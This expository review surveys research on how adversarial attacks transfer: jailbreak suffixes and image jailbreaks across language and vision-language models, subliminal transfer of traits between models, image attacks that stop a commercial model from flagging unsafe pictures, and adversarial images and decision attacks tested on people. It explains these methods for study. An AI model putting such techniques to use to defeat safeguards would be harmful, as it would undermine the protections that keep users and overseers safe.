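The 25 recipes also have much in common. Chang and colleagues group them into five families by source, and many are different filterings or mixtures of the same text. The families overlap too, since all of them draw heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One recipe kept only the 3% of documents that a filter for educational text rated highest. Its models had an average correlation of only 0.647 with those of other recipes, while the averages for the other 24 were between 0.748 and 0.801. More unusual data therefore made more difference, and a corpus with nothing in common with the others might make a lot more.

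A comparison with a model from outside the experiment supports the same conclusion. The research institute Ai2, which made DataDecide, also released OLMo 2 1B, a chat model of the same size with a different pretraining mix and almost the same post-training. The 150 models correlated with it at 0.636 on average, well below the 0.779 for different recipes within the experiment. All of these models are transformers (the design behind nearly all current chatbots), so the comparison doesn't show how much weaker the agreement would be with a different kind of system.

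The automated judge also often counted refusals as compliance. Two of the researchers labelled 383 replies by hand and classed 30% as non-refusals, compared with 55% for the judge. The 151 prompts judged to work on all twelve models therefore probably include some that the models refused. Twins also tend to write nearly identical replies, so a mistake the judge repeats on both would make them look more alike than they are.

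To check for this, the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models by hand. On these labels, without correction for noise, twins correlated at 0.635 and models from different runs at 0.479. The difference was 0.156, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.29, compared with 0.203 on the judge's labels for the same replies. Twins are probably more alike than models from separate runs, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

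### Subliminal learning

Other experiments have found that copies of one model share details that separately trained models mostly do not. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's traits from data with no visible connection to them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the researchers had filtered out anything that referred to the animal.

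This worked mainly when teacher and student were copies of the same model. Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation. If the student starts with the weights the teacher had before it acquired the trait, then learning to imitate any of the teacher's outputs can push the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the teacher's instruction works much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the teacher's internal representations, and that the student learns to add a similar direction. The effect of a direction depends on the network. Adding a trait's direction to a model usually helped it predict number sequences that the same model had written under that trait. But directions from an OLMo model made that model worse at predicting sequences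 from a Qwen model. Directions did help across two OLMo models from the same family, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason.

Skills seem to behave in a similar way. In one test in *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as the 9.3% scored by a control student trained on an ordinary model's answers.

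The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it generally disappeared if the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) differed between training and testing. It also depended on how many weights training could change, and vanished when training could change all of them, though later work did find it in a small model after full retraining.

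The later work, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), is the closest parallel to the jailbreak experiment. It varied the ancestry shared by teacher and student one part at a time, partly with the same DataDecide models, which have the OLMo design. The table shows how many students came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students. Pythia is another family of small open models.

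| Family | What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | The whole trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia | Starting weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia | Data order, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo | The whole trained model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo | Starting weights, not corpus | 37% | 2.1 points |
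| OLMo | Corpus, not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 points |

The transfer still occurred after every change, including a switch between the Pythia and OLMo designs, so teacher and student do not strictly need a shared starting point. But it was much weaker whenever they were not copies of one trained model. Tang and colleagues also found that transfer could be much stronger in one direction than in the other, as it often is with adversarial attacks.

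Subliminal learning is not direct evidence about jailbreaks, because the student learns a trait by training, whereas a jailbroken model gives way to a prompt. The two sets of results also disagree about models that share only their starting weights. Sharing them clearly helped transfer between Pythia models, but it did not make Chang and colleagues' models any more alike in their jailbreaks. Among the OLMo models, though, students that shared only the starting weights with their teacher did no better than students that shared nothing.

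## Image attacks that fail to transfer between vision-language models

In the largest test of whether image jailbreaks transfer between chatbots that accept pictures, images that jailbroke one model had almost no effect on the others. This was surprising because these chatbots combine image classifiers and language models, which are both vulnerable to transferable attacks. The result led researchers to ask what kinds of attack can transfer at all.

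### From pixels to words

Most open vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers. This is usually CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. A small connector network then converts the lists into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them along with the user's text. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, give the example of LLaVA, which joins CLIP to Vicuna, one of the language models that Zou and colleagues used to build their jailbreak suffixes.

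Developers usually take the encoder and the language model ready-made and train the connector themselves. Two models can therefore have the same encoder and language model but translate between them differently.

### More than 40 models, almost no transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image attacks on more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves, in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They started from random noise or an ordinary picture and adjusted the pixels step by step to make a model more likely to answer a set of forbidden requests. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

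In the first experiment, each attack targeted one of 30 models. Each image jailbroke the model it was made to attack across many requests, so the images were universal. But they had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model.

Next, they built three images, each meant to jailbreak a group of eight models at once, since such an image might have to exploit something the models have in common. Each image jailbroke all eight of its source models, even on new requests, but no model outside the group.

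Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this may be because there are so many possible images. Their images had 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 pixel values with 256 levels each, which allows about $10^{1,900,000}$ different images. A jailbreak suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) has only around $10^{100}$ possibilities. With so many images available, the search could probably find one that exploits a separate quirk in each of the eight models. An input that defeats several minds is therefore weak evidence of a shared exploit if the attacker had access to all of them. It is much better evidence if the input also defeats a mind that the attacker never used.

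### Models with the same starting point

Images did transfer between some nearly identical models. Schaeffer and colleagues started several models from the same encoder, language model and initial connector weights, then changed one detail of the training. On their source models, the images reached harmfulness scores of about 87.5%.

| How the target's training differed from the source's | Effect of the image on the target's score |
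|---|---|
| Extra training data | Rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% |
| Three passes through the data instead of one | Rose from about 30% to about 40% |
| Connector trained alone at first, then together with the language model | No transfer |

Transfer also faded as the target's training continued. It became much stronger when the researchers attacked eight near-copies of a target at once. Most targets then did almost as badly as if attacked directly, but the model whose connector was first trained alone resisted even this attack. It had the same ingredients as the others, so Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the way image information enters the language model is critical.

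Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming that transferable image jailbreaks don't exist, and they tried only one basic kind of attack. But they gave reasons to doubt an earlier report of success by Niu and colleagues, who had counted almost any answer that didn't begin with a stock refusal as a success, even nonsense, and had not reported how often the models complied without the image. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of the showcased requests to the target model without an image, the model gave nearly the same harmful answer.

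### Shared data and private representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, a follow-up that Schaeffer also worked on, offers an explanation. It hypothesizes that attacks on data, which every model receives in the same form, can transfer, while attacks on a model's own representation of that data transfer only if the two models arrange their representations in a similar way.

Two networks can compute the same function with different internal arrangements because each layer only has to work with the next one. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged, and so does rotating the whole representation if the next layer undoes the rotation. The training loss depends only on the output, so training does little to push two networks toward the same arrangement.

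The mathematical argument uses a network whose answer is a weighted sum of its representation, $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network stores the same information in a rotated or reordered form, described by a matrix $Q$, and adjusts its weights to match:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w$$

The two networks give the same answer to every input, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. But if an attacker adds $\delta$ directly to the representation, the first network's answer shifts by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$, and these shifts are usually quite different.

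For example, suppose the first network represents an image as $(3, 1)$ and has weights $(1, 0)$, while the second stores the same numbers in the opposite order, as $(1, 3)$, and has weights $(0, 1)$. Both output 3. Adding $(-4, 0)$ to each representation changes the first network's output to −1 but leaves the second's at 3.

If $Q$ is a random rotation and the representation has $H$ numbers, the attack typically keeps only about $1/\sqrt{H}$ of its strength. Some of the language models in the study use 4,096 numbers, so the attack would keep about 1.6% of its strength, and the remaining effect is as likely to push the answer away from the attacker's goal as toward it.

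The part of the argument about data attacks is true by construction because it assumes the networks agree on every input. Real networks agree on most ordinary inputs but can disagree on adversarial ones, as Nakkiran showed with flaws specific to a single network. So the mathematics gives a reason for representation attacks not to transfer, but only experiments can show whether data attacks transfer between real networks.

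The cleanest experiment used ten image classifiers that differed only in their training seed. The researchers built universal perturbations that made a classifier mistake one class of picture for another, and applied them either to the pixels or to the activations at an inner layer, changing nothing else. Both kinds worked on their source networks. The pixel perturbations worked almost as well on the other networks, while the inner-layer ones mostly failed.

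The language-model equivalent of an image attack is a soft prompt, which feeds lists of numbers into the model in place of word representations. Across eight models, soft prompts that jailbroke the model they were developed on mostly had no effect on the others, although the attacks were erratic even on the original model. They did transfer among 13 versions of one small Llama model, made by training it further on three datasets. Representations of the same text pointed in nearly the same direction in any two of these versions (a cosine above 0.9), but not in independently developed models (below 0.05).

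Some of the independent pairs still scored as high as 0.99 on the similarity measure CKA, so two models can apparently represent the same texts as similar while using different coordinates. Chang and colleagues likewise found that the refusal directions of separate training runs matched only after a rotation.

Finally, the researchers attacked 16 vision-language models from the family that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used, but with text instead of images. They built suffixes on two models at a time and tried them on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and were generally highest on models that had the same language model as one of the two source models. Sharing a vision encoder made little difference.

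The contrast with the images is striking but not quite fair, because the researchers supplied no pictures and so were in effect testing only the language models. Some of the 16 vision-language models shared a language model, so part of the transfer was between closely related systems.

In another test, the researchers skipped the encoder and connector and directly attacked the numbers that the language model receives. These attacks transferred, which suggests that the language models process these numbers similarly and that image jailbreaks fail to transfer because each connector converts images into numbers in its own way.

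Although every model receives the same pixels, the researchers treat an image as an attack on a representation. They reason that text is the native input of these models, and that an image reaches the language model as a disturbance of its internal state, a little like a brain implant in a person. This reasoning fits models with a separate connector better than models that process images and text together from the start. The researchers did not test the second kind, but Rando and colleagues had found poor transfer there too.

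### Images that did transfer to commercial models

Other image attacks have transferred very well, even to models whose internals the attackers could not see. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered photographs so that three open CLIP encoders represented them much like a different, chosen picture. They changed each pixel value by at most 16 on a 0-to-255 scale. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 described something like the chosen picture 95% of the time, compared with 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A description counted if an automated judge rated its similarity above 0.3 out of 1, which is a fairly low bar.

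In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the success threshold to 0.5 and used the same three encoders to attack ten newer commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Their attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 36.2% for Li and colleagues' attack. Two older attacks with the same budget averaged about 2% and under 1%, so a disturbance of that size is not enough by itself. On six of the models, reducing the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered the new attack's success rate from 81.4% to 47.7%.

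These attacks changed what the model took the picture to show, whereas the failed jailbreaks tried to make it answer forbidden requests. Any model that describes pictures has to learn to recognise a dog or a market, and it may pick up many of the same clues as CLIP, including the non-robust features that classifiers share. Nie and colleagues' alterations, when magnified, contained recognisable outlines of the target scene. But ordinary training doesn't teach models that a particular pattern means "ignore your restrictions", so an image jailbreak may have to rely on how its source model happens to respond to strange input.

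These attacks can still do harm despite their different goal. When Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to check pictures for unsafe content, it caught 76.3% of the originals but only 9.1% of the altered versions. Longer reasoning didn't reliably protect the model either, since high reasoning effort raised the success rate of their main attack on GPT-5.5 from 64% to 70%. Li and colleagues suggest that models reason only in text, after their vision components have misread the picture.

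Some of this transfer may come from similarity to CLIP rather than from the task of recognising things. In a preliminary check in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), an attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder, 52% on the related EVA-CLIP, and 45% and 39% on two encoders of other kinds. Companies rarely say which encoder they use, so results on commercial models can't separate the two explanations.

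### Jailbreak images with less freedom

Image jailbreaks can also transfer if the attacker constrains the search for an image. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, required their image to be smooth and to keep working after being shifted, rotated or resized. Without these constraints, an image that worked on 63% of one set of requests to its source model worked on only 2% with a newer model from the same family.

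With the constraints, one image transferred to several open models. The attack also reworded the requests. On four of these models, rewording alone succeeded about a quarter of the time, and adding the image raised this to 58%. On three small commercial models, the whole attack succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 20% for plain requests, so the image's contribution there is uncertain and probably modest.

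The constrained images contained shapes resembling letters. Cui and colleagues argue that these shapes transfer because many vision-language models learn to read text in pictures. If so, the attack again relied on something the models had all learned to interpret, which fits the hints that readable jailbreaks transfer better than nonsense. It also supports Schaeffer and colleagues' suspicion that their own images were too loosely constrained.

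A high attack success rate can include answers that the attack changed but did not control. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) used universal image attacks to try to make four open models include a chosen message in their answers. Across 6,615 comparisons, 66.4% of the answers changed, but only 50 (0.756%) contained any trace of the message. Their method passed the attack through a separate image generator that lost some of the message, so a more direct attack might do better.

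### What a shared exploit needs

These results suggest that minds in general can share an exploit only if it reaches them all in the same form. Behaving alike is not enough. Two people might give the same answer to every question while their brains encode the answers in different patterns of activity, so electrical stimulation that deceived one would probably be noise to the other. A sentence or a picture is a more plausible shared exploit, because both people can take it in and have learned what such things mean.

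To share an exploit, minds must also interpret the channel in similar ways. People looking at Nie and colleagues' altered photographs receive the same pixels as the commercial models but still see the original scene.

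## Adversarial images shown to people

An altered photograph may influence someone who sees only the original scene in it. Since 2018, researchers have tested this by showing people images built to fool networks. Their results seem to conflict, partly because discussions of them run together three claims:

- People can guess what wrong answer a machine will give.
- The images shift people's own choices slightly in the machine's direction.
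- The images deceive people as they deceive machines.

People can guess a machine's mistake about an image without making it themselves, just as a teacher can often tell how a pupil got a sum wrong. A slight shift in people's own judgments of the image would show that they and networks respond to some of the same patterns, but the attack would be a shared exploit only if it deceived people too.

### A glimpse of an altered photograph

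In an early experiment, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for only 63 or 71 milliseconds each. People make mistakes at that speed even with unaltered photographs, so a small effect is easier to detect. The brain also has little time to send signals from later stages of vision back to earlier ones, which makes it more like a network that passes information in only one direction.

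The researchers altered each photograph so that ten image classifiers would mislabel it, since images that fool many networks are more likely to fool another one. Human eyes see fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so the researchers added a layer to the networks that blurred pictures in a similar way. They changed each pixel value by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is enough to notice but, in their judgement, too little to change what a picture shows. They computed a separate alteration for each photograph, as did the later studies that altered photographs to shift people's own choices, so these experiments test whether attacks transfer to people but not whether a single alteration works across many photographs.

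After each photograph, ten flashes of random high-contrast pattern cut the viewing short, and the participant pressed a button to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog. As a control, the researchers flipped the alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept the alteration's size and texture but broke its match with the picture. On two networks held back for testing, the flipped alterations changed fewer than 1.5% of labels, while the unflipped attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

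People also made more mistakes with the proper version than with the upside-down control, but the difference was much smaller. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) republished the data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and put the gap in error rates at roughly 4 to 9 percentage points. Each participant judged up to three pairs of categories, and in 61 of the resulting 91 comparisons the person did worse with the proper version than with the control.

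People might make more mistakes on an altered picture of a cat because the alteration smudged the cat's ears, rather than because it made the cat look like a dog. To separate these explanations, Elsayed and colleagues included trials with no correct answer. They might alter a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog", with a slightly larger budget of 40/255, and make the participant choose between cat and dog. In all three pairs of categories, people chose the target category more than half the time, which smudging alone could not cause. This is the study's best evidence that the alterations carry some meaning for people. The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

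Elsayed and colleagues reported that their images generally did not fool people who had unlimited time to look. When Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people unlimited time with the cat and dog pictures, the error rate was 13.5% for the altered pictures and 8.9% for the controls. The researchers thought this suggested that the alterations might partly hide useful parts of the picture, which would also explain some of the original effect.

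### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can predict what a machine will call an image. They recruited 1,800 people for eight online experiments, in which each image stayed on screen until the person answered. Some were "fooling images", abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. The rest were digits, photographs and three-dimensional objects, altered to change the network's label. The alterations had no common size limit. The altered digits had up to 14% of their pixels changed, while the attack on photographs changed only about 2%, in one corner.

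The table gives the results in two ways. Zhou and Firestone counted how many people matched the machine's answer more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often the average person matched it.

| What people saw | What they chose between | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
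|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | Machine's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, guessing the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | Eight images to match one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
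| Altered digits | Nine digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | Machine's label and a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | Machine's label and a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The gap between the two measures is widest in the experiments with 48 labels. Someone choosing at random would match the machine on about one of the 48 images. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it on two or more images, and half of those who matched it on exactly one, as beating chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. None of the 335 people in these two experiments matched the machine on even half of the images.

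Nearly everyone has some ability to guess the machine's answer, but the ability is modest and depends heavily on the image. A few fooling images look like what the machine called them, such as one labelled "chain-link fence". On 21 of the 48 images, people agreed with the machine no more often than chance.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In one, 200 people saw ten of the abstract patterns with four possible labels each. When the three alternatives to the network's label were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. They chose it 28.5% of the time when the alternatives each shared some visible feature with the pattern, and chance would give 25%. For example, the network labelled one glowing orange curve a volcano, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The researchers picked these lookalikes by eye, which biases the test against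 agreement. But the network had the same labels among its 1,000 and still gave "volcano" a probability above 99%.

Agreement between people and the network also depended on which images were used. For each of ten categories, the researchers took the fooling image that people thought most like the category and the one they thought least like it. The network was equally confident about both, but people agreed with it far more often than chance on the first set and less often than chance on the second. When the researchers made new static images to fool two standard networks, people did not agree with the networks significantly more often than chance on any image.

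Their last experiment bears most directly on transfer. It used 20 fooling images to which ten networks nearly always gave the same label. Any two of the networks agreed on an image more than 90% of the time, but when the options included lookalikes, a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time, less often than two people did. An image can transfer almost perfectly between networks and still mean something else to people, or nothing at all. Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that visible attacks that transfer well tend to produce images that people find similar to the target. That was also true here when the alternatives were random, but the resemblance was too loose for people to reliably pick the target from similar options.

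Zhou and Firestone did not claim that the machine's mistakes fooled people. They pointed out that a person can see that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one, whereas a classifier has to pick a label and cannot express the difference. They also doubted that people could guess the machine's answer when an attack makes tiny changes to every pixel, as in the picture of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon.

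### Choosing between two pictures without a time limit

Tiny adversarial changes to images have a measurable effect on people. Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Because both versions plainly showed the same thing, a faint influence could tip the choice. Changes to each pixel value were capped at 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255, and about 390 people took part in each of three experiments.

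- In the first experiment, both pictures showed a cat, one altered to raise the networks' score for "cat" and the other to lower it.
- In the second, the picture showed something else. One version had an alteration towards "cat" and the other had the same alteration flipped left to right.
- In the third, the two versions had alterations towards different wrong categories, such as cat and truck, and the question alternated between them.

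Each experiment has a weakness that another avoids. In the first, an alteration might make a cat look more like a cat just by sharpening the picture. In the second, people might choose the version that looked more distorted. Neither explanation fits the third, because people gave different answers about the same pair of pictures depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks.

In all three experiments, people made the choice the networks predicted more often than chance, by about 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 in the others, averaged over the perturbation budgets. The effect grew with the budget but was present even at 2/255. At that budget in the third experiment, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network that the researchers had not used to build the images made it 85.3% of the time, a margin above chance about 18 times as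 large. Some participants were surely not paying attention, but Veerabadran and colleagues considered that a minor factor.

People made few mistakes when asked what a single altered picture showed, even at a perturbation size of 16/255. The alterations do influence people's answers, but only when the visible content doesn't make the answer clear.

The researchers also looked for the source of the shared sensitivity. They compared convolutional networks, whose design borrows from the brain's visual system, with networks that use self-attention, a mechanism from language processing that has no such origin. Images from both kinds of network shifted people's choices. When 396 people chose between the two kinds of image, they picked the self-attention images 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The alterations from the self-attention networks tended to follow the edges of objects,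 and people's preferences were weakly correlated with the strength of those edges.

Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images, and that a brain-like design is not the main reason. This shared sensitivity can't be just a quirk of one training set, because the participants did not learn to see from the networks' labelled photographs. It could come from the visual world the photographs depict, from the task of recognising objects, or from both.

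### Images built with robust networks

The effect on people is far larger when the source model is a robust network, meaning a classifier given adversarial training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people altered pictures for 200 milliseconds each, with no masking pattern afterwards, and asked them to classify each one as one of nine kinds of animal.

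They measured the budget by the overall size of the alteration instead of its largest change to any one value:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to one of the 150,528 values in the picture, each of which runs from 0 to 1. By this measure, two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise up to a size of 30 does not stop people recognising what a picture shows. The researchers therefore set 30 as their main budget. If the attacker spread it evenly, each value would change by about 20 of 255 steps. If the attacker changed only a tenth of the values, each of those could change by about 62 steps.

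At this budget, people failed to report the original category about 90% of the time when the images came from a robust network. When the attacker aimed for a particular wrong animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Images from an ordinary network of the same design had almost no effect, and neither did blending in part of a real picture of the target animal within the same budget. The attack also worked on photographs from the internet (55%) and on images that started as pure noise (70%). Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people failed to report the original category.

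Robust networks probably work better as source models because adversarial training leaves them relying mostly on visible shapes. An attacker has to change those shapes to change the network's answer, and people also rely on those shapes.

A toy model makes this clearer. Suppose the score for "dog" depends on two features, the visible shape of a muzzle and a faint texture. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ does best by moving the picture in proportion to the network's own weights $w$. If a person weighs the same features by $h$, the person's score moves by

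$$h\cdot\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{h\cdot w}{\|w\|}$$

Suppose a person's weights on shape and texture are $(1, 0)$ and the attack budget is 1. An ordinary network with weights $(1, 5)$ relies mostly on texture, so an attack on it moves its score by 5.1 but the person's by only 0.2. If adversarial training shrinks the texture weight to 0.2, the attack moves the network's score by 1.02 and the person's by 0.98. The person's score moves five times as far as before, even though the robust network is much harder to fool.

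The images typically needed about twice the perturbation budget to affect people as much as they affected a second robust network. Too little or too much adversarial training also made the images less effective on people.

### Where robust networks and people disagree

An image that works on both a network and a person shows only that the two overlap somewhere. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list several signs that robust networks resemble biological vision. For instance, images made with such networks can change responses in the visual cortex of non-human primates, a line of work that *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) continues. But Reznik and colleagues set out to find images that robust networks and people would respond to differently.

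Researchers used an image generator to search for pictures that one robust network would confidently put in one category and a second robust network in another, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 of these pictures with four leading robust networks. There was no perturbation budget because there were no original photographs. The analysis covered 60 people, who chose between the two categories with no time limit. Ten people judged each picture.

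Each network matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. This is partly because the two networks always gave opposite answers, so each choice a person made matched exactly one of them, and the four scores had to average about 50%. A network whose answers resembled people's would still have scored noticeably higher than the others, but none did. The majority answer among the other participants predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time, so the pictures were not hopelessly ambiguous.

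A fairer measure comes from 17 robust networks that the researchers did not use to make the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The search had selected pictures that split robust networks, so 67.3% probably understates how often the networks and people agree on ordinary photographs. Even so, a robust network can be confidently wrong, by human standards, about many pictures that people find fairly easy.

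### Inputs that only one network recognises

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for inputs that a network treats as identical but people do not, the reverse of adversarial examples. They called these model metamers because metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people cannot tell apart.

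A network discards information as it processes an image. If one of its layers kept only the sum of two pixel values, the pairs (3, 1) and (0, 4) would produce the same activity in every later layer. To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it until the activity at a chosen layer matched the activity produced by a natural photograph. Every later layer also matched, so the network gave both images the same label. If the network discarded only what people discard, people should also recognise the metamer as the same kind of thing as the photograph.

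In groups of about 20, people saw a metamer or a natural photograph, followed by a masking pattern, and chose among 16 categories. They did well with metamers from the early layers of standard networks but were close to chance with those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. All ten standard vision networks gave this result, as did two speech-recognition networks. Metamers from the late layers of the speech networks sounded like noise to people trying to identify a word.

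Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, but training with random noise of the same size did not. Even with the best networks, people recognised late-layer metamers less well than natural photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the most robust did not have significantly more recognisable metamers than the others, so robustness alone doesn't seem to bring a network closer to human perception.

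Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks, and those networks mostly failed to recognise them too. How well people recognised a set of metamers correlated closely with how well other networks did. Most of the mismatch between an ordinary network and a person is therefore specific to that network, like the flaws that Nakkiran isolated in image classifiers. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these network-specific mismatches, which fits the finding that it makes networks' remaining weaknesses more alike.

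People might also have private quirks of this kind, but nobody can check, because making a metamer requires access to the activity and connections inside the system. Feather and colleagues think such quirks are probably not inevitable in a good recogniser, since fairly simple changes to a network's design or training removed many of them.

### Do the images deceive people?

Brain imaging can show whether an alteration has an effect that people do not report. In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) scanned 14 people while they looked at 48 pictures for 300 milliseconds each. The pictures were unaltered, had random noise added, or had been changed by one of two attacks, with a budget of 48/255, that made a network label them all as gibbons. Participants pressed a button whenever a picture belonged to the same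 broad category, living or non-living, as the one before.

Participants' accuracy was between 96.6% and 99.2% in all four conditions, with no significant difference between them. In the scans, activity in early visual areas was more like the network's internal responses when the pictures carried an attack than when they carried random noise. Han and colleagues suggested that the early visual system registers adversarial noise differently and that later stages correct for it.

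Neither half of the result is very strong. The task was so easy that there was little room for errors, and half of the pictures were human or animal faces, so a participant who mistook one for a gibbon would still have answered correctly. The scans were noisy, and brain activity for the unaltered pictures did not significantly resemble the network's responses to them. A later imaging study, *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also used adversarial images to look for differences between networks and the brain.

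None of these experiments has produced an image that deceives people the way adversarial images deceive classifiers. Such an image would plainly show one thing, yet someone with time to look would confidently say it showed another. Most of what Elsayed and colleagues found depended on people being rushed. Without a time limit, the shifts Veerabadran and colleagues measured were a few percentage points and did not change what people said a picture showed.

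The results of Gaziv and colleagues come closest to showing a shared exploit, since people usually reported a different animal from the one originally pictured, but it is hard to decide whether they were wrong. With a perturbation budget of 30, a robust network can guide the attacker to draw recognisable parts of a bird onto a picture of a dog. If someone who studied the result for a minute would still call it a bird, it has become a rough picture of a bird, and both the person and the network have read it correctly. The attack would then have worked through a shared understanding of what birds look like, not through a shared flaw. The effect was about as strong at 800 milliseconds as at 100, which is some evidence for this view, but people would need to look for much longer to settle it.

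Other images might deceive people even though these did not. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it sometimes errs on noisy or naturally varied inputs, as people do. They add that people and networks need not have the same ones. Elsayed and colleagues also thought people with unlimited time might remain highly vulnerable to images that today's networks cannot help anyone find, because the brain has many feedback and lateral connections and the networks they used have none.

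## Attacks on human choices, and persuasion tactics used on language models

Researchers have shown people photographs altered using networks trained to label pictures, and people mostly resisted them. An attacker could instead train a network to behave like people, find out what misleads it, and try that on real people. Researchers have done this with simple decisions. Others have taken tactics that persuade people and used them on language models.

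### A network that stands in for people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built their attacks in three steps.

1. They recorded people playing a simple game and trained a small network to predict each person's next move. The network was recurrent, meaning that it keeps a running summary of what has happened so far.
2. They trained a second network, the adversary, to control what happens in the game. It scored a point whenever the first network made the choice the researchers wanted. The first network's weights stayed fixed.
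3. They let the adversary run the game for new people. In two of the three games, the first network followed each person's moves, and the adversary used its summary to decide what to do next.

The first step minimises

$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi^{n}_{t}\big(a^{n}_{t}\big)$$

where $a^n_t$ is the choice that person $n$ made on turn $t$, $\pi^n_t$ is the probability the network gave to that choice, and $\Theta$ stands for the network's weights. The loss is small when the network expected what people actually did. The researchers needed this stand-in because the adversary had to practise on far more games than people could play.

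| Game | People who supplied the training data | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | They chose the target square 70% of the time, against 50% for an even split |
| Reacting to common and rare shapes | 770 | 139 | They made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random |
| Investing money with a partner | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than a partner who repaid random amounts |

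The attacks transferred from a model of people to people, but the model was a copy of its target, much as Vicuna was partly a copy of ChatGPT. The results show that new people share habits with the people who supplied the data, but not that people share weaknesses with networks that learned something else.

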